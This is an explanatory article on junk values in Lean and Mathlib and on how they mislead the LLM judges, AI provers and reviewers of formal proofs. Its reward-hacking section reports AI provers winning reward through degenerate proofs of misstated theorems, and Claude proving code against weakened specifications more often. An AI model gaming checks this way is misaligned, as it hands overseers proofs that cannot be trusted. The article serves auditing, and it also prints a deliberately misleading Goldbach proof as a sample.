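The prompt's instructions about junk values mainly concern lemmas that hold in ordinary mathematics but fail in Lean because of a default value. The judge must count such lemmas as incorrect. For infinite sums, the judge must look for a missing convergence hypothesis and check whether a sum of 0 would contradict the claim. For example, the claim that a positive number is at most a divergent sum fails if the sum defaults to 0.

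The opposite case is the lemma that 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is at most 1. The default sum of 0 satisfies the claim, so there is no contradiction to report. The prompt defines a correct lemma as one that follows from the definitions, and this one does. A judge that gave the sum its usual mathematical meaning might still reject the lemma, but it has no instructions to look for lemmas that a junk value has made easy to prove.

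The prompt for the whole outline includes a veto on trivial lemmas: tautologies, restated hypotheses and facts that follow by mechanical rewriting. The veto might catch the claim that the lead of one kind of prime over another is at least 0, which is true of any natural number. But the prompt exempts short proofs that cite a powerful library theorem. The lemma about the harmonic series has such a proof, since Mathlib already contains the fact that the series diverges.

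The judge can also err in the other direction. Its list of values contains errors, and its instructions also class "the derivative of log is 1/x" as unprovable without a condition such as x ≠ 0. But Mathlib proves the `deriv` version for every x, because both sides are 0 at x = 0.

The one-sided emphasis is less serious than it looks, because a lemma is only a step in a proof, and Meiburg and colleagues point out that junk values are harmless there. If the theorem is stated correctly, an easy lemma that doesn't help prove it wastes at most a step. A false lemma is worse, because the prover can use its whole budget trying to prove it.

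Easy lemmas become a problem when the theorem itself is faulty, because an outline can then follow the degenerate proof throughout. ByteDance's judge might catch this, since it must veto any outline whose strategy contradicts the ordinary-language proof. For example, an argument that a series diverges would contradict a proof that bounds its sum. This safeguard works only if the ordinary-language proof follows the original problem. In the finished system, another model writes that proof from the Lean statement, so the proof may contain the statement's mistake.

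The prover's reward is 1 if Lean accepts the proof and −1 if not. None of the above applies to its training, which uses no judge and no list of junk values.

### Hilbert's rules for subgoals

The system in *HILBERT* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) also splits theorems into smaller goals, but its prompts restrict how those goals are written. A general-purpose language model writes the outline, and a specialized prover works on the subgoals. Under the prompts, the general-purpose model must not subtract or divide natural numbers in a subgoal unless the theorem requires it. It must write a fraction such as 2/3 with an explicit type, as in `((2 : ℝ) / 3)`, and convert natural-number variables to integers, rationals or reals before subtracting or dividing.

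These rules prevent truncation and rounding, so no judge has to recognize either afterwards. The rules are easy to check automatically, although Hilbert relies on the model to obey them. They do not cover division by zero on the reals, divergent sums or derivatives. They also cannot repair the theorem, because another rule forbids any change to it. If the original statement contains a truncating subtraction, the subgoals may contain it too, because the rules make an exception for what the theorem requires.

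Hilbert first gives the prover four attempts at each subgoal. The general-purpose model checks whether the subgoal is correct only if all four fail. Varambally and colleagues chose this order to save money, since the prover is cheaper to run and a proof shows that the subgoal is true. The check often finds missing hypotheses and truncation on the natural numbers. A subgoal that a junk value makes easy never reaches this check, because the prover proves it first.

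An easy subgoal, like an easy lemma in Seed-Prover, does no harm while Hilbert is proving a correctly stated theorem. But Varambally and colleagues plan to train future provers on Hilbert's proofs. A developer who turned the subgoals into separate training problems would reward the prover for solving each one, and so would need to check for easy subgoals as well as false ones.

### Reward hacking or a correct answer to the wrong question

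Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward without achieving what the designers wanted. The CombiBench proof fits this description because the designers wanted an argument about ubiquitous words, and the model got credit for a proof that relied on every word having period 0. If such proofs are reward hacking, the training set-up is at fault, and developers should expect more of them as provers improve.

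The other view is that the prover did what it was asked to do, since it proved the formal statement it was given. The kernel correctly accepted the proof, unlike in cases where a software bug lets a proof pass without a proper check. On this view, whoever wrote the statement made the mistake, and the degenerate proof is useful because it reveals that mistake.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues hold both views. They call the CombiBench proof an exploit, but they also stress that the cause is a "formalization defect", not a bug in Lean. They describe Aristotle's trivial proof of Erdős 124 as exploiting a weaker formulation, and a few lines later they recommend using AI provers to detect such errors.

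The two views are compatible, because one describes the training process and the other describes the proof. Which view matters more depends partly on what the prover was given. A prover given only the Lean code cannot determine that the author meant to exclude period 0. A prover also given the original problem could detect the mismatch and report it, so if it takes the reward instead, it makes sense to ask why.

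Some systems do report faults. *MechMath* (2026) describes a system that works out an informal proof before writing Lean. One ProverBench problem gives a formula for rational solutions of x² − dy² = 1 in terms of a parameter t, and the system noticed at the informal stage that the formula divides by zero when d = 1 and t = 1. *Ax-Prover* (2025) describes an agent given a problem about four different primes that supposedly add up to 190. A faulty translation had restricted the primes to single digits, and 2 + 3 + 5 + 7 is only 17. The agent noticed the error and proved the negation.

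Both of those statements were false, so an honest attempt to prove them was bound to get stuck. A fault that makes a statement easier to prove creates no obstacle that would prompt the prover to report it. Claude's results on CLEVER fit this pattern, since it proved programs correct against faulty specifications more often when the fault had weakened the specification.

A developer who wants a prover to report faulty statements can reward some of those reports without a human judge. Lean can check a proof that a statement's hypotheses imply `False`, so the training program could reward that proof, remove the statement and cancel any reward for proving it. A disproof can also earn a reward, as it did for AlphaProof. But no such proof can reveal the fault in the statement that the harmonic series has a sum of at most 1. That statement is true in Lean and its proof is correct, so only a comparison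 with the original problem can show that the prover should not have been rewarded.

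## Judging whether a finished proof rests on a junk value

A referee of a paper with a Lean proof has to decide whether the theorem Lean accepted is the one in the paper. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Rute (2025) asked how the Lean community should handle such proofs. Timothy Chow replied that famous conjectures are easier because experts can agree on a formal statement in advance, whereas perhaps nobody except the author has read the formal version of a lemma in a preprint. He thought an average referee would struggle to match the formal version to the written one, even with the author's help.

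Junk values that occur only inside a proof are harmless, so a review starts with the statement and turns to the proof last.

### The order of a review

1. Find the main theorem in the compiled project with Lean's `#check` command, and compare it with the theorem in the paper.
2. Read every definition that the statement uses, and every definition that those use, down to Mathlib's own.
3. List the total functions in what you have read, with the type of number each one works on.
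4. For each function, write down where the ordinary operation is undefined and what Lean returns there. Work out whether the statement allows those inputs.
5. If it does, substitute the value and see whether the statement becomes easier, false or silent.
6. If it becomes easier, find out whether the proof takes advantage of that.

Yaël Dillies gave a similar checklist in the discussion that included Voss and Zhu. It begins with the statement and all the definitions leading up to it, and it includes the `#check` step because a bug once made Lean drop a faulty theorem without a visible error.

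Step 3 takes some care because Lean's notation is flexible. The Lean community's guidelines warn that a file can replace the standard natural numbers or their basic operations, and then prove something that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's manual suggests printing the statement with an external checker that ignores custom notation. For ordinary files, the setting `pp.numericTypes` makes Lean show the type of each numeral, which reveals any unintended use of 1/2 in the natural numbers. A static checker can help with the list, but only for the operations it covers.

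Many reviews can end at step 4. If a statement divides by n + 1 for a natural number n, the denominator is never zero, so the value of 1/0 has no effect on the theorem.

### What the automatic checks compare

The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on. A finished proof should use at most Lean's three standard ones, and any other entry means someone left out part of the proof, assumed something extra or relied on compiled code. Junk values do not appear in the list because they come from definitions.

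Repeated kernel checks protect against bugs in a kernel. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, Lean's kernel and an outdated version of an independent kernel both accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that a public collection now contains 36 checkers. Even if all 36 worked perfectly, they would accept that 2 − 3 = 0 on the natural numbers, because it follows from the definition of subtraction.

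The comparator tool checks the statement only by comparing it with the one in a trusted file. According to its documentation, Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool also builds both files in a sandbox, so that malicious code in the submission cannot interfere, and confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms.

These checks cannot detect a truncated subtraction in both files. If the proof's author also wrote the trusted file, a match shows only that the author's two files agree.

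Some trusted files leave a definition for the solver to fill in, and comparator then checks only its name, type and axioms. Suppose the solver must give the value of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. The solver could answer 0 and prove it, since Lean assigns 0 to a divergent sum. The solver could also give the sum itself as the answer, which makes the proof trivial. In a similar example from Reservoir, a solver asked to settle the Riemann hypothesis answers that it is equivalent to itself. The documentation therefore requires a further check of every such answer, possibly by a person.

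### A false version of Goldbach's conjecture

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately wrote a misleading version to see whether it would pass Lean's checks. It covers even numbers n from 6 upwards and asks for two odd primes p and q. Instead of p + q = n, it requires a truncated difference to be 0. In Lean, such a theorem and its proof can be this short:

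```lean
theorem looks_like_goldbach (n : ℕ) (hn : 6 ≤ n) (he : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p ≠ 2 ∧ q ≠ 2 ∧ p + q - n = 0 :=
  ⟨3, 3, by norm_num, by norm_num, by norm_num, by norm_num, by omega⟩
```

The proof uses the primes p = 3 and q = 3 for every n. At n = 20, p + q − n is 6 − 20, which is −14 in the integers and 0 in the natural numbers. In the natural numbers, p + q − n = 0 means only that p + q ≤ n, which is true of these primes whenever n ≥ 6.

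All six kernel checks in Comparator Live accepted Karazoupis's proof, which used the standard definitions of subtraction and primes and no extra axioms. Karazoupis then tested the pair 3 and 3 on 999,998 even numbers with exact integer arithmetic, and the pair failed for all but one of them.

That failure rate reflects the range tested, not how often Lean or AI provers make errors. There are 999,998 even numbers from 6 to 2,000,000, and 3 + 3 equals only the first, so a larger range would push the rate even closer to 100%. The experiment shows that a theorem like this can pass every check, but it doesn't show how often one would occur by accident, because Karazoupis built the fault on purpose.

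A reviewer who follows the steps above finds the fault at step 4, because nothing in the statement prevents p + q from being smaller than n. Reversing the subtraction would not help, because n − (p + q) = 0 only means that p + q is at least n, and since there are infinitely many primes, suitable p and q always exist. Writing p + q = n fixes the statement.

Another clue is that the proof never uses the hypothesis that n is even. Without that hypothesis, the theorem would also cover n = 11, which cannot be the sum of two odd primes because two odd numbers have an even sum. Authors often include hypotheses they do not need, so an unused one is weak evidence by itself. But if the intended claim would be false without it, the formal statement cannot be the intended one.

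Karazoupis worries more broadly that a fault like this could go unnoticed in a development of millions of lines. One weak comparison in the final statement is enough to cause such a fault, even if the rest of the mathematics is sound. But a reviewer who has confirmed the statement and its definitions does not need to search the proof for faults of this kind.

### Tracing the proof

To find a theorem's axioms, Lean follows every reference in its proof to earlier theorems and definitions. A short program can follow the same references and report any lemmas about undefined cases. In Mathlib these include:

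| Undefined case | Lemma to look for |
|---|---|
| Division by zero | `div_zero`, `inv_zero` |
| Truncated subtraction | `Nat.sub_eq_zero_of_le` |
| Series with no sum | `tsum_eq_zero_of_not_summable` |
| Function that is not integrable | `MeasureTheory.integral_undef` |
| Function that is not differentiable | `deriv_zero_of_not_differentiableAt` |
| Infimum of an empty set of natural numbers | `Nat.sInf_empty` |

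This search gives many false alarms, because ordinary library proofs use the same lemmas. For example, Mathlib's law (ab)⁻¹ = b⁻¹a⁻¹ holds for all a and b in a field, including 0. If k is the inverse of 0, then setting a = 0 and b = 2 gives k = k/2, which is true only if k is 0. The proof of the law therefore has to use `inv_zero`, and so does every proof that cites the law, even one that only rewrites 1/(2 · 3). Similarly, Mathlib's rule for taking a constant factor out of an infinite sum has no convergence condition, so its proof has to cover divergent series.

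Searching only the author's own files removes most of these alarms. A reader can then check whether each remaining use only covers one case of a general law or whether the whole argument depends on it.

Tracing can also miss real faults. For example, the one-line proof that one kind of prime never falls behind another cites no lemma about subtraction. Tactics such as `omega`, which finishes the proof about 3 and 3, may also handle truncation without citing the lemma on the list.

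A more reliable test is to replace the operation with an unknown function that agrees with it wherever it is defined, and to ask whether the theorem still holds. For the harmonic series, the modified statement is

```lean
∀ S : (ℕ → ℝ) → ℝ, (∀ f, Summable f → S f = ∑' n, f n) →
  S (fun n => 1 / ((n : ℝ) + 1)) ≤ 1
```

This is false, because S could return 2 for every divergent series. The original bound therefore depends on the junk value. By contrast, (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c passes the test when the inverse is treated as the unknown function, because (a + b)·k = a·k + b·k for any value k that the function returns at c.

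For the misleading theorem about primes, the unknown function replaces subtraction. One possible function returns 1 whenever Lean's subtraction would truncate. With that function, the result is 0 only if p + q = n, so proving the theorem for every possible function would prove Goldbach's conjecture for even numbers from 6 upwards. The original theorem is easier only because Lean's subtraction returns 0 when it truncates.

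The test has two limitations. First, a long proof may stop compiling after the replacement because Mathlib's lemmas are about the original operation, so only a counterexample such as S = 2 is conclusive. Second, a theorem can depend on a junk value without being faulty. The change-of-variables formula fails the test because its two sides could take different unknown values when neither integral exists. It is still useful because it gives the classical theorem when the integrals do exist, whereas the harmonic series statement has no content apart from the junk value.

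A reviewer can settle this last point in Lean by stating the intended claim without the total function and trying to derive it from the submitted theorem. The classical change-of-variables formula follows immediately from Mathlib's version, but deriving p + q = n from p + q ≤ n would require a new proof of the conjecture.

### A number that does not exist

A statement can also mention an undefined object without gaining anything from its junk value. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, give an example about the least natural number n for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. There is no such n, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. Slightly simplified, their Lean version is:

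```lean
def NoSolution (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∀ x y : ℕ, x + y ≠ n
noncomputable def least : ℕ := sInf {n | NoSolution n}
noncomputable def r : ℚ := 1 / (least + 1)

theorem square : (r + 1) ^ 2 = r ^ 2 + 2 * r + 1 := by ring
```

The infimum of the empty set is 0, so `least` is 0 and r is 1. The proof never uses either value, since the identity holds for every rational number. Tracing would find no use of the junk value, and the proof would still work if an unknown function replaced the infimum.

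Bastounis and colleagues still call this a mistranslation, because on paper the definition of r presupposes that the least number exists. Whether the error matters depends on how the rest of the paper uses r. If a later argument uses the definition to obtain an equation with no solutions, that argument is wrong. A reviewer can expose the problem here by asking for a proof that the set is not empty.

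No program can do this for every statement. The same paper considers definitions of this form for a family of polynomials and shows that no algorithm can determine in every case whether the least number exists, not even one that could tell whether any given computer program eventually stops. However, a referee has only one statement to judge and can require its author to supply the missing proof.

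### Statements that rest on thousands of lines

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), Kevin Buzzard lists four questions to ask about AI-generated Lean code. The first is whether the Lean statement matches the informal one. His example is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which a, b and c can be any natural numbers, which is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement uses no undefined operation, so a reviewer who looked only for junk values would miss the error, but trying a = b = c = 0 reveals it.

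The next step is to check that the code compiles, which can require a powerful computer. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His own computer ran out of memory, and the code compiled only on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The proof is long, but the theorem takes one line to state and needs no new definitions.

Other theorems are much harder to review because their statements need many new definitions. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite groups. The file containing the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library, and about 5,600 of those lines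 contain the definitions that matter for the statement. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional entries in the list.

A junk value could occur anywhere in such definitions. For example, `Nat.card` returns 0 for an infinite group, so a definition that requires `Nat.card G ≤ 100` admits every infinite group as well as the finite groups with at most 100 elements. The final statement would show only the definition's name, so the reviewer would have to open the definition to see the problem.

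According to Buzzard, by far the strongest evidence that the classification is stated correctly is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof rules out any mistake in a definition that would leave out one of the sporadic groups, because the theorem would then be false. But it would not reveal a mistake that made one entry in the list so broad that it covered many other groups, since this would make the theorem easier to prove. Test lemmas showing that each definition excludes the groups it should would help catch this second kind of mistake.

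Sometimes the formal theorem is not the paper's main result. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. Buzzard counted 290 theorems with code, and in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main results, and Buzzard had no reason to think that the papers would fail the tests. But a reader who sees that a paper comes with a Lean proof might assume that it proves the main theorem.

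### Why Erdős problem 124 had a short proof

In November 2025, Harmonic's prover Aristotle solved Erdős problem 124 from its Lean statement. The problem was on the website that Thomas Bloom set up around May 2023 to collect Erdős's questions and track progress (Alexeev, *Formalization of Erdős problems*). In the discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, started by Nguyễn (2025), Buzzard wanted someone to check the statement before anyone celebrated, and noted that the solution was very short. James Hanson warned against reading too much into its length, since nobody can rule out a three-page elementary proof even of Fermat's Last Theorem.

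The problem starts with a finite set of whole-number bases d, all at least 3, for which the sum of 1/(d − 1) is at least 1. An example is 3, 4 and 7, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large number is a sum of powers of these bases, using each power of each base at most once.

The current formal version of Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* contains a subtraction and an inverse in the expression `(d - 1)⁻¹`. Neither produces a junk value, because every d is at least 3 and so d − 1 is at least 2. Rounding is not a problem either, because Mathlib has no inverse on the natural numbers and the expression must use a type with fractions. If the set of bases is empty, the sum is 0 and the hypothesis fails. Something other than a junk value must therefore explain why the proof is short.

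It comes from the exponents, which start at 0. Every base therefore supplies a 1, because d⁰ = 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the available powers in order are

1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, …

Suppose the powers used so far add up to S and can make every number from 0 to S. If the next power m is at most S + 1, adding it extends the range to S + m without a gap. This condition always holds. For each base d, let M be its first unused power. The powers of d before M add up to (M − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (m − 1)/(d − 1) because M ≥ m. The fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, so summing over all the bases gives S ≥ m − 1. Every natural number is therefore a sum of the required kind, not only the sufficiently large ones.

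If the exponents start at 1 instead, no base contributes the power 1. The total S falls by the number of bases, and the argument no longer works. Without a further condition, the answer can even be no. For the bases 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16, the fractions add up to about 1.02, but every available power is even, so no odd number is a sum of them.

In their audit, Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the easy version a misformalization, but in Nguyễn's thread Bloom called it a correct formalization of a problem that Erdős had asked in at least one source. The easy version appears in two problem collections from 1997, and the harder one in a 1996 paper that Erdős wrote with Burr, Graham and Li. Bloom suggested that Erdős might have miswritten the problem in 1997, but stressed that this was speculation.

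Bloom's account fits the Lean code better because the code matches the 1997 wording, but the audit is correct that the result is weaker than the 1996 question. On either account, replacing every total function in the statement would have left the problem just as easy. Google DeepMind's file now has separate theorems for exponents that start at 0 and exponents that start higher, and credits Alexeev and Aristotle only with the first.

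## Whether the library's conventions should change

Guards, static checkers and test lemmas all take Mathlib's conventions as fixed, but a library could also treat undefined operations differently. Avigad (2020), in *Foundations*, lists four ways to handle a function such as division. A library can give bad inputs a fixed value, as Mathlib does, give them a value that nobody can identify, return a special "undefined" result, or restrict the function to inputs where it makes sense. A fifth is to adopt a logic in which some expressions refer to nothing.

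Proof assistants differ on this, and so do libraries for the same proof assistant. Dominic Mulligan compared several on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, and Carneiro (2015), in *618*, added Metamath. The entry for Isabelle/HOL is from Paulson (2021), in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*.

| System or library | 1/0 |
|---|---|
| Mizar, HOL Light, Isabelle/HOL | equals 0 |
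| Rocq (formerly Coq), standard real numbers | is a real number, but an unknown one |
| Rocq, CCorn library | needs a proof from the user that the divisor is nonzero |
| Agda | needs the same proof, but Agda tries to find it first |
| Metamath | lies outside the domain of division, and evaluating it anyway gives the empty set |

### Requiring a proof

According to Meiburg and colleagues, division in earlier versions of Lean took a proof that the denominator is nonzero. A function of this kind is easy to define, and Loreaux's test fraction, 1/((2/3) + (4/5)), shows what it is like to use:

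```lean
def sdiv (a b : ℚ) (_ : b ≠ 0) : ℚ := a / b

example : ℚ :=
  sdiv 1 (sdiv 2 3 (by norm_num) + sdiv 4 5 (by norm_num))
    (by norm_num [sdiv])
```

The fraction is just 15/22, but the last of its three proofs is about an expression that contains the other two. In Boldt's thread, Loreaux posted a trick that lets Lean recognize numerals such as 3 and 5 as invertible, but the outer denominator still needed its own proof.

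Rewriting is also harder when division takes a proof that the denominator is nonzero. Carneiro warned of the same problem with square roots that take a proof. If `hb` proves b ≠ 0, Lean's `rw` command cannot replace b with an equal number c in `sdiv a b hb`, because `hb` would still be about b. The command fails with an error that the "motive" is not type correct. In the thread that Voss started, Patrick Johnson predicted that users would see this error all the time.

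In the same thread, Eric Wieser gave an example where attaching the proof helps. Mathlib has two ways to add an element a to a finite set s. One accepts any a, so the law that the sum of f over the new set is f(a) plus the sum over s needs the condition that a was not already in s. The other requires a proof of that condition as an input, so the law needs no condition. Reid Barton thought this was the general pattern. He reasoned that anyone who writes n − 1 needs to know that it is one less than n, so they must prove n ≥ 1 anyway, and including the proof in the expression makes it available to later automation.

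Barton and Mario Carneiro had already argued about this in *37*, a thread started by Buzzard (2020). Carneiro's counterexample was the theorem that n > 1 implies n − 1 > 0. Under the stricter design, stating it would require a separate proof that n ≥ 1, which is otherwise unnecessary. Buzzard wanted Lean to find the proof needed for subtraction automatically, using a tactic called `schoolkid`. Carneiro replied that Lean would then be running `schoolkid` constantly, even when nobody needed the result. Buzzard later acknowledged in Voss's thread that finding such proofs automatically sounds hard, even though a mathematician sees at once that √(x² + 1), for example, is nonzero.

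Requiring a nonzero divisor would also not stop division from rounding. The exponent 3/2 that became 1 in Tao's project has a nonzero divisor, so Lean would still have accepted it.

### Returning an optional value

If division returns an optional value, 1/0 is `none` and no proof is needed. But 1/x + 2 then adds 2 to something that may not be a number. Jason Rute pointed out in Buzzard's thread that anything that uses a partial function becomes optional too. Carneiro called Mathlib's optional subtraction "strictly worse" to work with than the truncated kind, because the user still needs the same assumptions and rewriting no longer works well.

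Optional values make some new theorems possible. In Inoue's (2025) thread *Lean does not panic when division by zero*, Trebor Huang asked how to state that √(x/(x − 1)) is defined exactly when x ≤ 0 or x > 1. With Mathlib's usual functions the question does not arise, because the expression has a value for every x, including 0 at x = 1. Kenny Lau defined versions of division and the square root that record when their results exist, and proved the theorem in two short lines.

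Optional values do not remove every misleading witness. The claim that some number a satisfies 1/a = 1/(a + a) is false on paper but true with optional division, because both sides equal `none` at a = 0. Yury Kudryashov suggested in Inoue's thread that a library built on top of Mathlib could offer a stricter equation, which holds only if both sides are defined and equal. A tactic would translate each statement back into ordinary Mathlib for the proof. Kudryashov had no time to write it, and thought almost any project to formalize a nice theorem mattered more.

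A type that includes infinity works in a similar way, and it helped Meiburg and colleagues find a gap in the proof they were formalizing. The written proof starts with any sequence of quantum states and repeatedly shrinks the difference between two quantities by a fixed factor. One of the quantities can be infinite, in which case the difference stays infinite. The formal proof therefore had to begin by finding a sequence with a finite difference. That was easy, but Meiburg and colleagues say they could not have caught the problem if they had defined relative entropy as an ordinary real number.

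### Logics with undefined terms

In a free logic, an expression can be meaningful without referring to anything that exists. *Axiomatizing Category Theory in Free Logic* (2016) describes one that runs inside an ordinary proof assistant. This logic has a large domain of objects, only some of which count as existing, and "for all" and "there exists" range over only those. The claim that some x has 1/x = 0 is then false, as it should be, because 0 exists and 1/0 does not, so they cannot be equal.

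The claim that some a has 1/a = 1/(a + a) is still true in this logic, because at a = 0 both sides are the same nonexistent object. Other free logics make an equation false if its sides are undefined. In those logics a = 0 no longer satisfies the claim, but as Paulson notes, x ≠ x then holds whenever x is undefined. The claim that some x has 1/x ≠ 1/x becomes true at x = 0, so people writing formal statements would still need guards, but in different places.

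Paulson finds this less natural than a system where x = x always holds, and observes that free logics have not caught on. One possible reason is that definedness is seldom an issue in practice, while a free logic "puts it front and centre all the time". Paulson criticizes three-valued logics, in which a whole formula can be undefined, more strongly because their users give up classical logic without gaining any of the attractive technical properties of intuitionistic logic.

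Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto (2026), in *Many Logics, One Methodology*, are more favourable to free logic, which they say handles undefined terms in a principled way. They work on formal metaphysics, where the assumptions built into a mathematics library can cause paradoxes. They accept that a single classical foundation may be the most effective choice for industrial verification.

### Hiding the junk value

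Voss suggested keeping a default value but preventing proofs from using it. Lean's `opaque` keyword does this, since the kernel never looks inside an opaque definition. Voss's example was subtraction, and the same idea for division is:

```lean
opaque hidden (a : ℚ) : ℚ := 0
def hdiv (a b : ℚ) : ℚ := if b = 0 then hidden a else a / b
```

Dividing 1 by 0 now gives `hidden 1`, a rational number about which Lean can prove only what is true of every rational number. Reading `/` as this division changes some statements and leaves others as they were:

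| Statement about rational numbers | With 1/0 = 0 | With a hidden value |
|---|---|---|
| Some x has 1/x = 0 | provable | neither provable nor refutable |
| If 1/x = 0, then x = 5 | refutable | neither |
| For all x, x · (1/x) = 1 | refutable | refutable |
| Some a has 1/a = 1/(a + a) | provable | provable |
| For all a and b, (a/b)² + 1 > 0 | provable | provable |
| For all a, b and c, (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c | provable | neither |

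The benefit, shown in the first row, is that the beginners' exercise no longer has a trick solution. Similarly, a hidden default for infinite sums would block the proof that 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is at most 1.

Even if the library hid its default values, facts that hold for any value could still be proved, as Gabriel Ebner pointed out to Voss with the example (a/b)² + 1 > 0. The theorem that one kind of prime never falls behind another could be proved too, because every natural number is at least 0. FormalMATH 5164 would also stay false. For b = 1, 2 and 3, b² − 4b would be an unknown natural number, so b² − 4b + 5 would be at least 5 and the set N would still lack 1 and 2.

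Ebner also warned against sharing one hidden value between operations, since Lean could then prove that x/0 equals x % 0. Isabelle has theorems of this kind. In Paulson's example, Isabelle allows the description "the natural number less than 0" even though no number fits it. All impossible descriptions of a natural number give the same unknown number, so "the natural number less than 0" equals "the smallest even prime greater than 2".

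The second row shows that hiding the value would make statements harder to audit. At present a prover can refute "if 1/x = 0, then x = 5" by taking x = 0. If the value were hidden, the prover could neither prove nor refute the statement, so a faulty statement would look like a hard problem.

The last row shows the loss of a convenient law, and there are others. Loreaux regards it as a feature of Mathlib that the inverse of the inverse of x is x for every x. Kyle Miller noted that laws like this one force the value at 0. Suppose f is an inverse function with x · f(x) · x = x and f(f(x)) = x for every x, and let y = f(0). Then f(y) = 0, so y = y · f(y) · y = 0. Truncated subtraction has a similar justification, using the rule that a − b ≤ c exactly when a ≤ b + c. When a < b, taking c = 0 gives a − b ≤ 0, so a − b must be 0 because it is a natural number.

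Joseph Myers observed that Mathlib's odder values for the real square root, logarithm and arcsine are the real parts of the usual complex values. For example, Mathlib defines √(−4) as 0, the real part of 2i, and log(−2) as log 2, the real part of log 2 + πi. Winston Yin was then happy to call such values unconventional instead of junk.

### Recompiling with a different value

Yin had earlier proposed that Mathlib should compile whatever its junk values are, and that somebody should change them periodically to check. Moritz Doll and Sébastien Gouëzel replied that Mathlib deliberately relies on some of the values so that theorems need fewer hypotheses.

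For division, the test would produce mostly false alarms. Loreaux noted in *guaranteed junk value*, a thread started by Buzzard (2024), that Mathlib's definition of a field requires the inverse of 0 to be 0. With any other value, the law that the inverse of the inverse of x is x would fail at x = 0. Every proof that cites the law would then break, even one that only applies it to 3. Carneiro expected anyone who changed a junk value to see the effects on the rest of the library immediately. Loreaux answered that a failure early in the build can stop Lean from reaching later files, so some uses would stay hidden.

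Success would be more informative, particularly with a hidden value, because a proof that still compiles then does not depend on what the value is. Switching to another known value is a weaker test. For example, the statement that some x satisfies 2/x = 3/x is true if every a/0 is 0, and also if every a/0 is 1. Neither test would flag a theorem like the one about the primes, which is true whatever the subtraction returns.

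The test is more practical for a project's own definitions. Buzzard defined a power series whose textbook sum starts at n = 1. Starting at 0 was easier in Lean, and the extra coefficient was 0 because Mathlib's set of divisors of 0 is empty. Buzzard worried that Mathlib might change this, and considered explicitly setting the coefficient at n = 0 and seeing what broke. Someone could instead make that coefficient opaque to test whether any proofs depend on its value. Any failures would be in the project's own files, where a person or an AI agent could try to repair each proof by showing that n is never 0 there.

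### The dispute over the present design

Mathlib's contributors mostly defend the conventions from experience. In Boldt's thread in December 2025, Loreaux said they were "pretty convinced" that junk values are worth the risk of misreading. Riccardo Brasca agreed that the solution is imperfect but said every alternative that looks better at first turns out worse. Buzzard argues that mathematicians don't divide by zero, so they never encounter the difference, and that readers have to check every definition in a statement anyway.

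In Gouëzel's favourite example, truncated subtraction makes a formula more accurate. A composition of n is a way to write n as an ordered sum of positive integers. The number 3 has four compositions: 3, 2 + 1, 1 + 2 and 1 + 1 + 1. In general, n has 2ⁿ⁻¹ compositions. With ordinary subtraction, this formula fails at n = 0, because 0 has one composition, the empty sum, but 2⁻¹ is 1/2. In Lean, 0 − 1 is 0 for natural numbers and 2⁰ is 1, so the formula holds for every natural number.

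James Hanson granted that junk values are probably the most convenient approach in Lean's type theory, but objected to writing the resulting operations as `/` and `-`, which mean something else nearly everywhere outside certain proof assistants. In February 2026, in the thread *Norm num and junk values*, started by Darylgolden (2026), Hanson called the behaviour of 1/0 "a fundamental UX failure of Lean". Lean rejects `[0, 1, 2][5]` with a detailed error message because it cannot prove that the list is long enough, but it evaluates 1/0 to 0 without a warning.

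Contributors considered new symbols in Buzzard's 2020 thread. Floris van Doorn proposed `∸` for truncated subtraction, and Johan Commelin suggested that Lean should reject an ordinary minus sign between natural numbers. Carneiro objected that this would also reject 3 − 2, and that a special symbol would make correct formulas such as 1 + 2 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 harder to read. Gouëzel thought complicated solutions to "a non-existing problem" would only make things worse, but was willing to accept a warning in the editor.

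People on both sides of the debate support warnings. Hanson wanted one at the very least, and Thomas Murrills, who defended the conventions, suggested that tactics could warn when they simplify something like 1/0. Murrills preferred the warnings on by default, while Violeta Hernández wanted them to be opt-in because Mathlib has legitimate uses for junk values. A warning about 1/0 would not help with a statement about 1/x, where the zero appears only after someone substitutes it for x.

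Benzmüller and colleagues also don't ask for such conventions to be abolished, but they want them to be visible and open to revision. One of their examples is a theorem that a single number x equals y/0 for every y, which they expect most philosophers of mathematics to find untenable. In December 2025, in the discussion that included Voss and Zhu, Timothy Chow raised a related worry that if Mathlib became the final authority on definitions, mathematicians might have to accept some oddity of Lean.

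### When AI systems write the statements and proofs

In 2020, Rute would have guessed that partial functions would feel natural in a theorem prover before AI could formalize mathematics. By January 2026, AI could do this, but Voss was still defending 1/0 = 0 in Inoue's thread as an acceptable trade-off, arguing that theorem provers were not advanced enough to make partial functions convenient.

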